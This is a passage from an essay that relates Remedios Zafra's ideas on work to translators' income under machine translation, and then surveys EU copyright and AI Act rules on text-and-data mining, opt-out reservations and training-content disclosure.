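Zafra's aim of doing "less and better", which for her includes no longer building one's identity on work, has a similar limit. A salaried academic can write one good article instead of four and keep the same salary, but a translator paid by the page who translates half as many loses half her income unless clients pay more for better work. Machine translation gives clients a reason to pay less.

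### What the law asks of AI companies

Zafra makes no proposal on AI law or copyright in either the 2023 or the 2024 interview, though she may have made one elsewhere. An announcement in *Digital Rights* (antolloveras, 2025) gives only the subject and speakers of a discussion between her, the novelist Belén Gopegui and the computational linguist Carmen Torrijos, organised by the Spanish public body Red.es.

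European law deals mainly with the copying of works. CATEDU, a centre for educational technology in Aragon, explains in its teaching materials that the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows researchers to mine texts and data. The directive also allows companies to do so unless the rights holder has reserved the work. Under the EU's AI Act, companies offering general-purpose models must also have a policy for respecting such reservations and publish a summary of their training content (Rubí Puig, 2024, *Reglament d'intel·ligència artificial i drets d'autor*). These rules leave it to the author to object. The manifesto's signatories want companies to ask first, and they deny that the mining exceptions cover AI training at all. CATEDU describes the rules in this area as still developing.

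In *Convivencia de la IA y los titulares de derechos de autor*, the Spanish lawyer Aguayo Martínez (2026) asks the broader question of whether the advantages of AI justify encouraging its unstoppable development. Copyright law cannot settle that question, and it does not limit how many forms a university can send its staff or how many articles it can expect from them.
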